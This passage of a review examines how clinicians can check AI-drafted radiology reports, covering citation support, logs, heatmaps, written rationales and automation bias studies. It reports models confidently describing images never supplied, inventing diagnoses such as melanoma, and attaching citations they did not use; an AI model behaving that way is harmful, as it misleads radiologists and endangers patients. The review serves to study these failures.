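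Older results are similar. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They asked 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. In one case a parent asked about a child who had bumped her head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

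These researchers also graded the answers against physician-written criteria. They found no relationship between the share of supported statements and the quality of the answer (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means none and 1 is a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. A subset of shorter questions did show a correlation, but it was only 0.06. So in this setting, readers could learn almost nothing about an answer's quality from how well its citations supported it.

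A guideline can support a sentence in the report and still not apply, because a newer edition has replaced it or because it covers a different kind of patient. For example, guidelines for lung nodules found by chance typically exclude people who already have cancer, for whom a small nodule is more worrying. A report that recommends waiting a year could quote such a guideline exactly and still be wrong for a patient with cancer.

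### Citations that come after the answer

Models often cite documents that they did not use to form their answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an earlier finding that up to 57% of citations in systems of this type are "post-rationalised", meaning the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a suitable document. Agnoli and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for their results, though their study could not test it.

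One way to detect such citations is a version of the blanking test for heatmaps: remove the document and run the model again. For a document *d* and a claim *c*, *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a counterfactual attribution score:

CAS(*d*, *c*) = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose a model recommends a three-month follow-up CT in 95 of 100 runs with the guideline and 93 of 100 without it. The score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, so the guideline had almost no influence on the recommendation, even if the draft cites it every time. If the model made that recommendation in only 15 of the runs without the guideline, the score would be 0.80 and the citation would be largely faithful.

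*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the cause inside a model using activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run to see which of them affect the output. The model's internal representation of its answer was not the critical link in the decision to cite, although the researchers had expected that decision to depend heavily on it. The citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

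Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained this way with the models they started from, on four sets of questions each. The rate of post-rationalised citations didn't change measurably in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and rose by about three percentage points in the other. This isn't very surprising, because the training didn't reward the agents for citing the passage they had actually used.

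For someone checking a report, support matters more than faithfulness. If a post-rationalised citation leads to a current guideline that recommends what the draft recommends, the radiologist can rely on the guideline. But the same citation would mislead an engineer who wanted to know why the software kept recommending CTs and started by correcting the cited document. A faithful citation also doesn't help the patient if the model followed an outdated guideline.

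### A log of the model, the inputs, the edits and the signature

For each report, the software keeps a timestamped log of which images and documents it received, which version of the model processed them, what text came out, what the radiologist changed and when she signed. If the log is complete and nobody can alter it later, it proves that these events happened, but it doesn't show whether the radiologist's changes were right.

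A radiologist who signs a draft without changing it may have checked every statement and agreed, or she may not have looked. The recorded times help a little, since nobody can study a chest CT in four seconds, but a ten-minute interval doesn't prove that she spent it on the scan.

In practice, the log can also be incomplete. A supplier might update one component of its software without changing the version number, or a radiologist might dictate a correction in another program. An auditor would then have an orderly log that did not describe what happened.

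The entries for the inputs can show that an X-ray reached the model, but not that the model used it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of the kind common in AI evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

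The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Overall, it named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or declined to diagnose. Some of the most common invented diagnoses were emergencies or cancers, such as heart attack and melanoma. The same thing could happen in a hospital whenever an image upload fails. A good log would reveal the problem because the entry for the image would be missing, but the draft report would look like any other.

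It is harder to notice when a model has received an image and ignored it. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions from a standard benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contained enough clues to the answers. The model could also write explanations that readers could not always tell from genuine ones. A correct answer with a convincing description of the image therefore doesn't show that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about answers given with an image present, and compares the model's answers with and without the image as an indirect test.

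Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the way developers train the models. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the correct answer, and let *H* stand for uncertainty. Standard training penalises a model according to how uncertain it remains about the answer. The best possible model that uses the image has an average penalty of *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), and the best that ignores it has *H*(*A* | *Q*). The advantage of using the image is the difference:

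*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

If most answers can be predicted from the question alone, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it, so training barely favours the model that uses the image. For example, in a clinic where 95% of chest X-rays are normal, a model that always predicts a normal report will do well on average, even though it is wrong about every abnormal X-ray.

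Ahmed and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models to refuse blank and mismatched images. Across ten base models, the share of such images that the models treated as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved real images of the right kind that were mismatched, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also led one model to wrongly refuse valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

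If the software processes another patient's X-ray, the log can be accurate from beginning to end and the report completely wrong. The log gives the number of the study that the software processed, so anyone who compares it with the doctor's order will spot the mix-up. But nothing in the draft would prompt anyone to make that comparison.

### From traced sentences to a correct report

Suppose a draft recommends a CT in three months for a 9 mm nodule, with links to last year's report and to a guideline. For the links to establish that the recommendation is right, all of the following must be true:

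1. The sources are correct. Last year's radiologist saw a nodule and not a blood vessel, and the guideline rests on good evidence.
2. They are current. The nodule is still about 9 mm, and no newer guideline has replaced the one in the draft.
3. They are about this patient. The earlier report is hers, and the guideline covers someone with her medical history.
4. They support the statement. The guideline recommends three months for a nodule of this size and type.
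5. The inference is sound. The draft hasn't ignored anything that would change the conclusion, such as a second nodule.

A link tells the radiologist where to look, and this may be enough to check the fourth condition in a few seconds. The others require knowledge of the patient, the scan or the medical literature. (A sentence can also be true when a condition fails, just as someone can guess correctly. The conditions describe what a trace needs in order to vouch for a sentence.)

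The first condition can be difficult even for experts. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers AI that classifies bone marrow cells, a task in which experienced specialists disagree about borderline cases. Gitau argues that the "ground truth" in such fields is partly a professional convention, so a model with 94% accuracy agrees with a particular group of experts 94% of the time. Experts also disagree about some radiological findings. In the CheXthought data, readers agreed well on pneumothorax but poorly on pneumonia.

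Even if every sentence met all five conditions, the report could still be wrong, because traceability applies only to the sentences in the report and does not show whether any findings are missing. A draft with ten perfect sentences about the heart, the bones and the left lung is fully traceable, but it is dangerously wrong if it omits a tumour in the right lung.

In the Seoul study, CT scans of ten patients showed miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs and often a sign of tuberculosis. None of the five models reported the nodules in any of these patients. This may not be a fair test of the models, because the nodules can be hard or impossible to see on an X-ray, but no link in those drafts could have led a reader to them. Omissions were also the main problem in the study by Agnoli and colleagues, where missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that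 the overviews lost.

CheXTR shows that a real system's reports can be almost fully traceable but far from perfectly accurate. When its language model wrote the reports, 99.7% of the findings it predicted appeared in a sentence linked back to the list of findings. But its F1 score for detecting the findings in radiologists' reports was only about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was demanding because the model had to choose from 5,264 names, and some of its errors may have been near-synonyms of the correct ones.

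A better format might make omissions traceable. If the software had to report on every important condition, it could not silently skip a pneumothorax. It would have to write "no pneumothorax", and that statement could have a link. CheXTR's template already does something similar. When the model finds nothing in a common region, the template adds a statement that the region is normal.

This would help, because an explicit false statement is easier to challenge than an omission. But the link for "no pneumothorax" would lead to both lungs, so the radiologist would have to examine both to check it, just as they would without the link. A list also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. And if the software writes "normal" wherever it has found nothing, it will falsely reassure the reader when it misses an abnormality.

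### An illustrative example with 1,000 X-rays

In this invented example, a hospital uses AI to draft reports on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show an important finding. The drafts miss 15 of these findings. They also add a false finding, with its own highlighted box, to 20 of the 900 normal studies. Every sentence has a trace, including "The lungs are clear", which links to an outline of both lungs.

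| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports a finding, with a box | 85 | 20 | 105 |
| Draft reports no finding | 15 | 880 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Traceability is 100%, and 35 reports are wrong.

Suppose a radiologist opens every highlighted box and judges each one perfectly. She looks at 105 X-rays and removes all 20 false findings. The 15 omissions are among the other 895 drafts, about one in every 60, and no box marks them. If she relies on the boxes, 15 ill patients will get a normal report. To find the omissions, she has to read the 895 X-rays herself.

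More accurate boxes would make the 85 real findings quicker to confirm, but there would still be 20 false findings and 15 missing ones.

### The case for traces

Traces are still useful because they save the radiologist time. A chest CT can consist of several hundred images, so a link to the right one saves her from searching for a nodule that the draft mentions. An exact quotation from a guideline saves her from reading the guideline. She could use that time to look for what the draft left out, but she might equally well use it to sign more reports.

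A trace makes some errors obvious. In the Seoul study, for example, Lingshu reported a breathing tube that wasn't there, and a box around the empty windpipe would have exposed the error. If a draft describes a nodule as "unchanged" but has no earlier scan to link to, software can flag the sentence before a radiologist sees it. Software can just as easily flag a box on the left paired with the word "right".

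Locations can also improve automatic checks. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes a model that predicts both whether a reported finding is real and where it should be. It matched assessments based on verified findings more closely than did a model that judged only whether statements were real, because the simpler model could not detect location errors.

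Catching omissions requires evidence from outside the draft. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a separate image classifier scores each X-ray for nine findings, and a language model compares the scores with the report. If the score for a pneumothorax is high and the report doesn't mention one, the system can flag the omission. Because this check starts from the image, it can find omissions that can't be found by tracing the draft's statements. It works only for the nine findings, and only if the classifier hasn't missed the same finding as the report.

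Logs are most valuable after something has gone wrong. If a hospital discovers that one version of its drafting software has been swapping left and right on images from a particular X-ray machine, it can use a good log to list every report produced with that version and machine, have radiologists reread those scans, and contact the patients. Without a log, it would have to recheck every report or risk leaving errors uncorrected. Gitau also recommends audits that identify patterns of error and report them to the developers. For example, if radiologists keep deleting the same false finding, the record of their edits will show it.

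Finally, a log helps establish who was responsible for an error. If a surgeon operates on the wrong side, it matters whether the software wrote "left" or the radiologist changed "right" to "left". But knowing who wrote the word doesn't settle who should answer for the error. Gitau points out that the European Union's AI Act requires traceability without resolving how to divide responsibility among a clinician who accepts a bad recommendation, the developer of an overconfident model and the hospital that introduced it without adequate safeguards.

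## Do explanations help radiologists reject wrong AI output?

Explanations help in some experiments and mislead in others. In a small mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when it came with a heatmap, although the design leaves some doubt about whether the heatmap was the cause. Written explanations are riskier because readers accept more wrong diagnoses when the reasoning is well written.

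### How software computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common methods of computing a heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used it in an experiment on chest X-rays.

Grad-CAM works on image classifiers, which pass a scan through many layers of filters. The last layers produce a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a rounded edge, appears in each part of the image. The classifier that Kayser and colleagues trained produced 1,024 maps of 7 × 7 cells. The rest of the calculation runs like this:

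1. The software picks one output to explain, such as the score *y* for "nodule".
2. For each feature map *A*ₖ, it works out how much *y* would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. The average over all the cells is the map's weight, *α*ₖ.
3. It multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: heat = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …).
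4. It stretches the small grid to the size of the scan and colours it.

Suppose there are only two maps. One responds to rounded edges and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to ribs and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and turns red. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to zero, so the cell stays uncoloured.

A chest X-ray is about 35 cm wide, so each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is about 5 cm across. A 9 mm nodule fills a small part of one cell, and the smooth outline on the screen comes from stretching the grid to the size of the image. The third step also hides any evidence against the finding.

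The weights come from the model's own calculations, so the heatmap has a real connection to the output. But it only gives a location. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, puts it as "where, not why" in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

### Written reasons and confidence scores

Software can write a rationale, such as "rounded opacity with sharp margins", before or after it produces an answer. The model that Kayser and colleagues built predicted a finding first, then wrote a rationale based on that prediction and the image. They trained it on explanations from real radiology reports, so it also learned to express certainty and doubt the way radiologists do.

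Developers can instead ask a language model to reason step by step towards a diagnosis, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, and every wrong diagnosis came with incorrect reasoning. This ought to give an attentive reader a chance to notice the error.

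A confidence score is often not a probability. Pesapane warns residents that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. It would mean that only if the software were *calibrated*, so that about 87 of every 100 patients with that score had cancer. *Discrimination* is the tendency of patients with cancer to score higher than patients without it. Halving every score would not change discrimination, but it would make calibrated scores too low. Calibration can fail when software moves between hospitals. A score tuned on a dataset in which half the patients have cancer will be far too high in a screening programme, where fewer than one in a hundred do. When a language model's output includes a confidence score, the model may have generated that number the same way it generates words.

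Confidence scores and risk estimates still influence readers. According to *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rechkemmer and Yin found that confidence scores significantly affect people's trust in a model, though its accuracy matters more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate.

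### Convincing, faithful and useful explanations

An explanation can be convincing and faithful without helping anyone spot an error. For example, "rounded opacity with sharp margins" may accurately describe what the model responded to, even if the opacity is a blood vessel.

To be useful for checking, an explanation has to widen the gap between how often a radiologist accepts right output and how often she accepts wrong output:

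gap = P(accept | output right) − P(accept | output wrong)

Suppose that without explanations a radiologist accepts 90% of correct findings and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Persuasive explanations might raise these rates to 95% and 50%. She would then trust the software more, but the gap would shrink to 45 points. If the explanations instead led her to accept 90% of correct findings and only 15% of wrong ones, the gap would grow to 75 points.

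For this reason, surveys of trust are weak evidence about safety. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven imaging studies and found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of them. Whether that is good depends on how often the AI was right. Trust may also depend partly on how familiar the AI's reasoning is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087).

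### Heatmaps in mammography

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) measured how heatmaps affect radiologists' readings when the AI is wrong. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations alone, with AI recommendations, and with AI recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. Two had little experience, two had a moderate amount, and two had a great deal.

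The AI gave each examination a category similar to those of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Without telling the readers, the researchers shifted 30% of these recommendations by one category. That is a plausible mistake, but one category can be the difference between a follow-up scan in six months and a biopsy. In half the altered cases, the readers saw the advice before making a decision. In the other half they decided first, and the researchers counted how often they then gave up a correct reading for the wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results:

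| | AI advice alone | AI advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice that came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Gave up a correct reading for wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

After statistical adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of these errors by 0.56 and 0.61 respectively. Applied to the error rates without heatmaps, these odds ratios would lower both rates to about 24%, a smaller drop than the raw counts show (to 17 or 18%).

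The least experienced radiologists gained the most from heatmaps. When wrong advice came first, they followed it in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps, and with heatmaps they still went wrong in about one altered case in six. But each subgroup has only two people and 60 readings, so the difference between 41.7% and 30.0% is seven readings.

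The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. The heatmap condition appears to have come last, after the readers had seen every case twice and spent a whole session with an AI that was often wrong. They may have become more sceptical with practice, in which case the heatmaps explain only part of the improvement.

The researchers also created the errors artificially, by altering the recommendation after the model had produced it. If they left the heatmaps alone, as seems likely, readers saw a wrong category next to a heatmap for the original one, and the mismatch could have alerted them to the error. A real error doesn't produce this mismatch, because the wrong output and its heatmap come from the same faulty calculation.

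The test also differed from ordinary screening because half of the examinations showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The researchers present their results as evidence that heatmaps can reduce this kind of error, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

Image-based explanations have had smaller or narrower effects in other experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review that rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

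Susanne Gaube and colleagues had earlier tested annotations on chest X-rays. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that doctors in internal and emergency medicine read the X-rays significantly better with annotated advice. The radiologists' improvement was not significant, but they became more confident.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports the clearest gain for radiologists. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with the help of AI. Those who saw explanations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain must have come from specificity, which works out to about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but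 not find more disease.

### Written reasons on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues directly compared heatmaps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. Three experienced radiologists had rated the suggestions and explanations for correctness beforehand.

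Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written rationale than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a fairly accurate explanation, such as one that correctly described a real shadow but drew the wrong conclusion from it. With written explanations of this kind, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

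Heatmaps could mislead too. When the AI was right but the heatmap was poor, or the AI was wrong but the heatmap looked good, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, showing a heatmap and a rationale together raised accuracy by 6.3 points, but a reader can't know whether the explanation is as good as the suggestion.

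The participants' preferences were a poor guide. On average, they ranked the version with written reasons best and the version with heatmaps worst. They also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate, although both versions used the same classifier.

### The Seoul study of language-model advice

A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026, tested written reasons with a good model and a bad one. (Accounts of who led it differ. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song, while RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* names Taehee Lee. A podcast page from AJR (2026) describes a separate article by Song and colleagues on much the same question, which may explain the confusion.)

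Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from a Korean teaching collection, including X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. They worked without AI in the first session. In the second, they received a suggested diagnosis and a rationale from one of two models, assigned at random. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the written descriptions, but the model also changed, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

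Better rationales made readers more likely to accept suggestions, which helped when the suggestion was right and hurt when it was wrong. The odds of rejecting a right suggestion were multiplied by 0.79, and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. For example, a reader who would otherwise reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones would, with better rationales, reject about 25% of the right ones and accept about 42% of the wrong ones.

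Whether that helps her overall depends on the model. For every 100 suggestions from the 76% model, she would keep about four more right diagnoses and accept about three more wrong ones, so the gains and losses are nearly equal. For every 100 from the 27% model, she would keep one more right diagnosis and accept nine more wrong ones.

In one case from the study, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the chest wall that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The model's diagnosis was synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him on their own, but all five chose the right diagnosis after reading the model's excellent rationale.

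Expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would cut the imaginary reader's chance of accepting one from 30% to about 19%. Readers who were confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80).

The models' confidence had the largest effect on what the researchers call "adequate interaction", which roughly means taking good advice and refusing bad advice. Confidence multiplied the odds of adequate interaction by 3.82, compared with 2.06 for the reader's expertise. A likely reason is that the models were more often right when they were confident, so readers who followed confident advice did well. The effect of confidence was weaker among experts, and it would presumably reverse for a model that was confidently wrong.

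The study had ten readers and used teaching cases, which tend to be harder than routine ones, so the exact ratios may not carry over to an ordinary department.

### Can step-by-step reasoning do better?

Spitzer and colleagues think explanations can help. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others got a diagnosis from GPT-4, either with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the first of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified. The radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those working alone and 7.2 points over those given little or no explanation.

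The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures for how often the radiologists' answer matched the model's first diagnosis don't really support this:

| What the radiologist saw | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
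| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between how often radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses, but it did this by making them more willing to accept right ones. They followed wrong ones about as often as the group with no real explanation did. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% in the plain format. On its own it outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in the model's accuracy in one analysis, but not when they kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats.

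The figure for wrong diagnoses also rests on very little. With 80% of 20 cases right, only four were wrong.

The list of five named options misled radiologists the most. Those who saw it matched the model's wrong first choice most of the time, possibly because such a list looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth.

### Explanation or validation?

Some researchers and developers hope that explanations can make an AI system safe to use even when its accuracy is uncertain. Others think only validation can do this. Validation here means testing the software on many patients, not a radiologist's check of one draft. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists what such a test should establish, including whether the patients resembled one's own, how well the software performs on outcomes that matter, and what happens when it is wrong.

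One argument for validation is that an explanation covers a single output, while an error rate has to be measured across many. Even a hundred sensible heatmaps don't show how many nodules the software misses. It is also hard to judge an explanation without already knowing whether the output is right. Suppose the software reports a vessel as a nodule because it is a "rounded opacity with sharp margins". To reject that reason, the radiologist has to see that the opacity is a vessel, in which case she doesn't need the explanation. If she can't see that, the explanation will probably persuade her to accept the finding.

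Defenders of explanations can answer that even if validation shows that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the draft in front of her is one of them. She needs information about that particular case, such as a heatmap over the wrong lung. The circularity is also only partial, because an explanation can direct her attention to something she would have recognised but hadn't looked at. The experiment in which explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms fits this account.

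Explanations can also reveal shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose a model has learned to report pneumonia whenever the word "portable" is printed in the corner of an X-ray, because the sickest patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. The model will do well in tests at the same hospital, where the shortcut works. An engineer who looks at a few hundred heatmaps and sees that corner highlighted will find the problem before the model is used at another hospital.

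But heatmaps won't expose every shortcut. If a model reports a pneumothorax based on a chest drain, the tube used to treat one, the heatmap will highlight the correct side of the chest and look reasonable. The model will still miss the patients who have no drain yet and need one most. The form of the explanation also matters. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that classifies how far a cancer has spread, one format let radiologists check individual lesions but not the logic behind the stage. A more abstract format exposed errors in the overall decision, but radiologists found it hard to interpret. They most trusted the format that resembled their own clinical reasoning.

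On balance, the evidence favours validation. Explanations reduced errors in some experiments, but written ones also made readers more likely to accept wrong answers, and readers' preferences were not a guide to which format was safer. A hospital therefore has to measure the effect on its own radiologists by counting how many of the software's real errors they accept with and without an explanation. Explanations can help experts, and engineers looking for shortcuts in the model, as their defenders say, but in both cases someone still has to test whether the suspicion was correct.

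## Do radiologists notice when the AI is wrong?

Often they don't. In most experiments where researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong, radiologists accepted a good share of the errors, and experienced readers had particular trouble when the software had missed something. The size of the effect varies widely, though, and very little of the evidence comes from AI-drafted reports.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

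*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
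|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the least experienced readers got two or three of the 12 right, and the most experienced got five or six. The most experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions swayed them too. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

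The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with accuracy without AI. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. An AI system that is wrong 30% of the time would also be unusually bad for a product in clinical use.

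Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label.

### When the software misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores them from 0 to 100. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software, then read the same 60 with its prompts six weeks later. The researchers chose the mammograms to include 14 cancers that Lunit had missed and 14 normal examinations in which it had marked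 something harmless.

On the missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the software.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded readers' fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract doesn't.) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct prompts did not change how readers looked at the images.

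Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the software had not marked the cancer. That is plausible, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, seen no prompt there and decided it was harmless.

On the 14 normal examinations where the AI raised false alarms, however, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie reproduces one of these examinations, a mammogram with three AI prompts that scored only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI and two did with AI, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

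However, the readers all did the AI round second, and a growing reluctance to recall women could partly explain both changes. Readers who recall fewer women miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The test set was also unusual, with cancer in 40 of the 60 examinations, and the readers had little experience of working with AI.

Other studies show AI helping. AuntMinnieEurope mentions one from the following week in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. In another eye-tracking study, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, radiologists were more accurate with AI and paid more attention to suspicious areas. These results are compatible with the missed cancers. If a prompt draws attention to one part of the image, it helps radiologists find a cancer there but may make them more likely to miss one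 elsewhere.

### Aneurysms that weren't there

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can kill. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how readers respond when software marks an aneurysm that doesn't exist. Nine readers assessed 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had mistaken a normal feature, such as a loop in a vessel, for an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers were certain there was no aneurysm at these spots.

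| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the residents' change was statistically significant. With AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. Yet the software raised their sensitivity for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. All three groups read faster with AI.

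The instructions probably strengthened the effect, because readers had to look at the AI marks before the original images. The test also included no aneurysms that the software had missed. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. The mammography readers' results suggest this confidence is risky.

A radiologist can also notice an error and go along with it anyway. Two of the readers told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe in, because of the possible legal consequences. Researchers at Brown University found that wrong AI results misled radiologists even in fairly clear cases, and they suggest a similar motive in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023). If a radiologist wrongly overrules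 the AI, the disagreement is on record in the patient's file, even if she has usually been right to overrule it.

### Errors planted in draft reports

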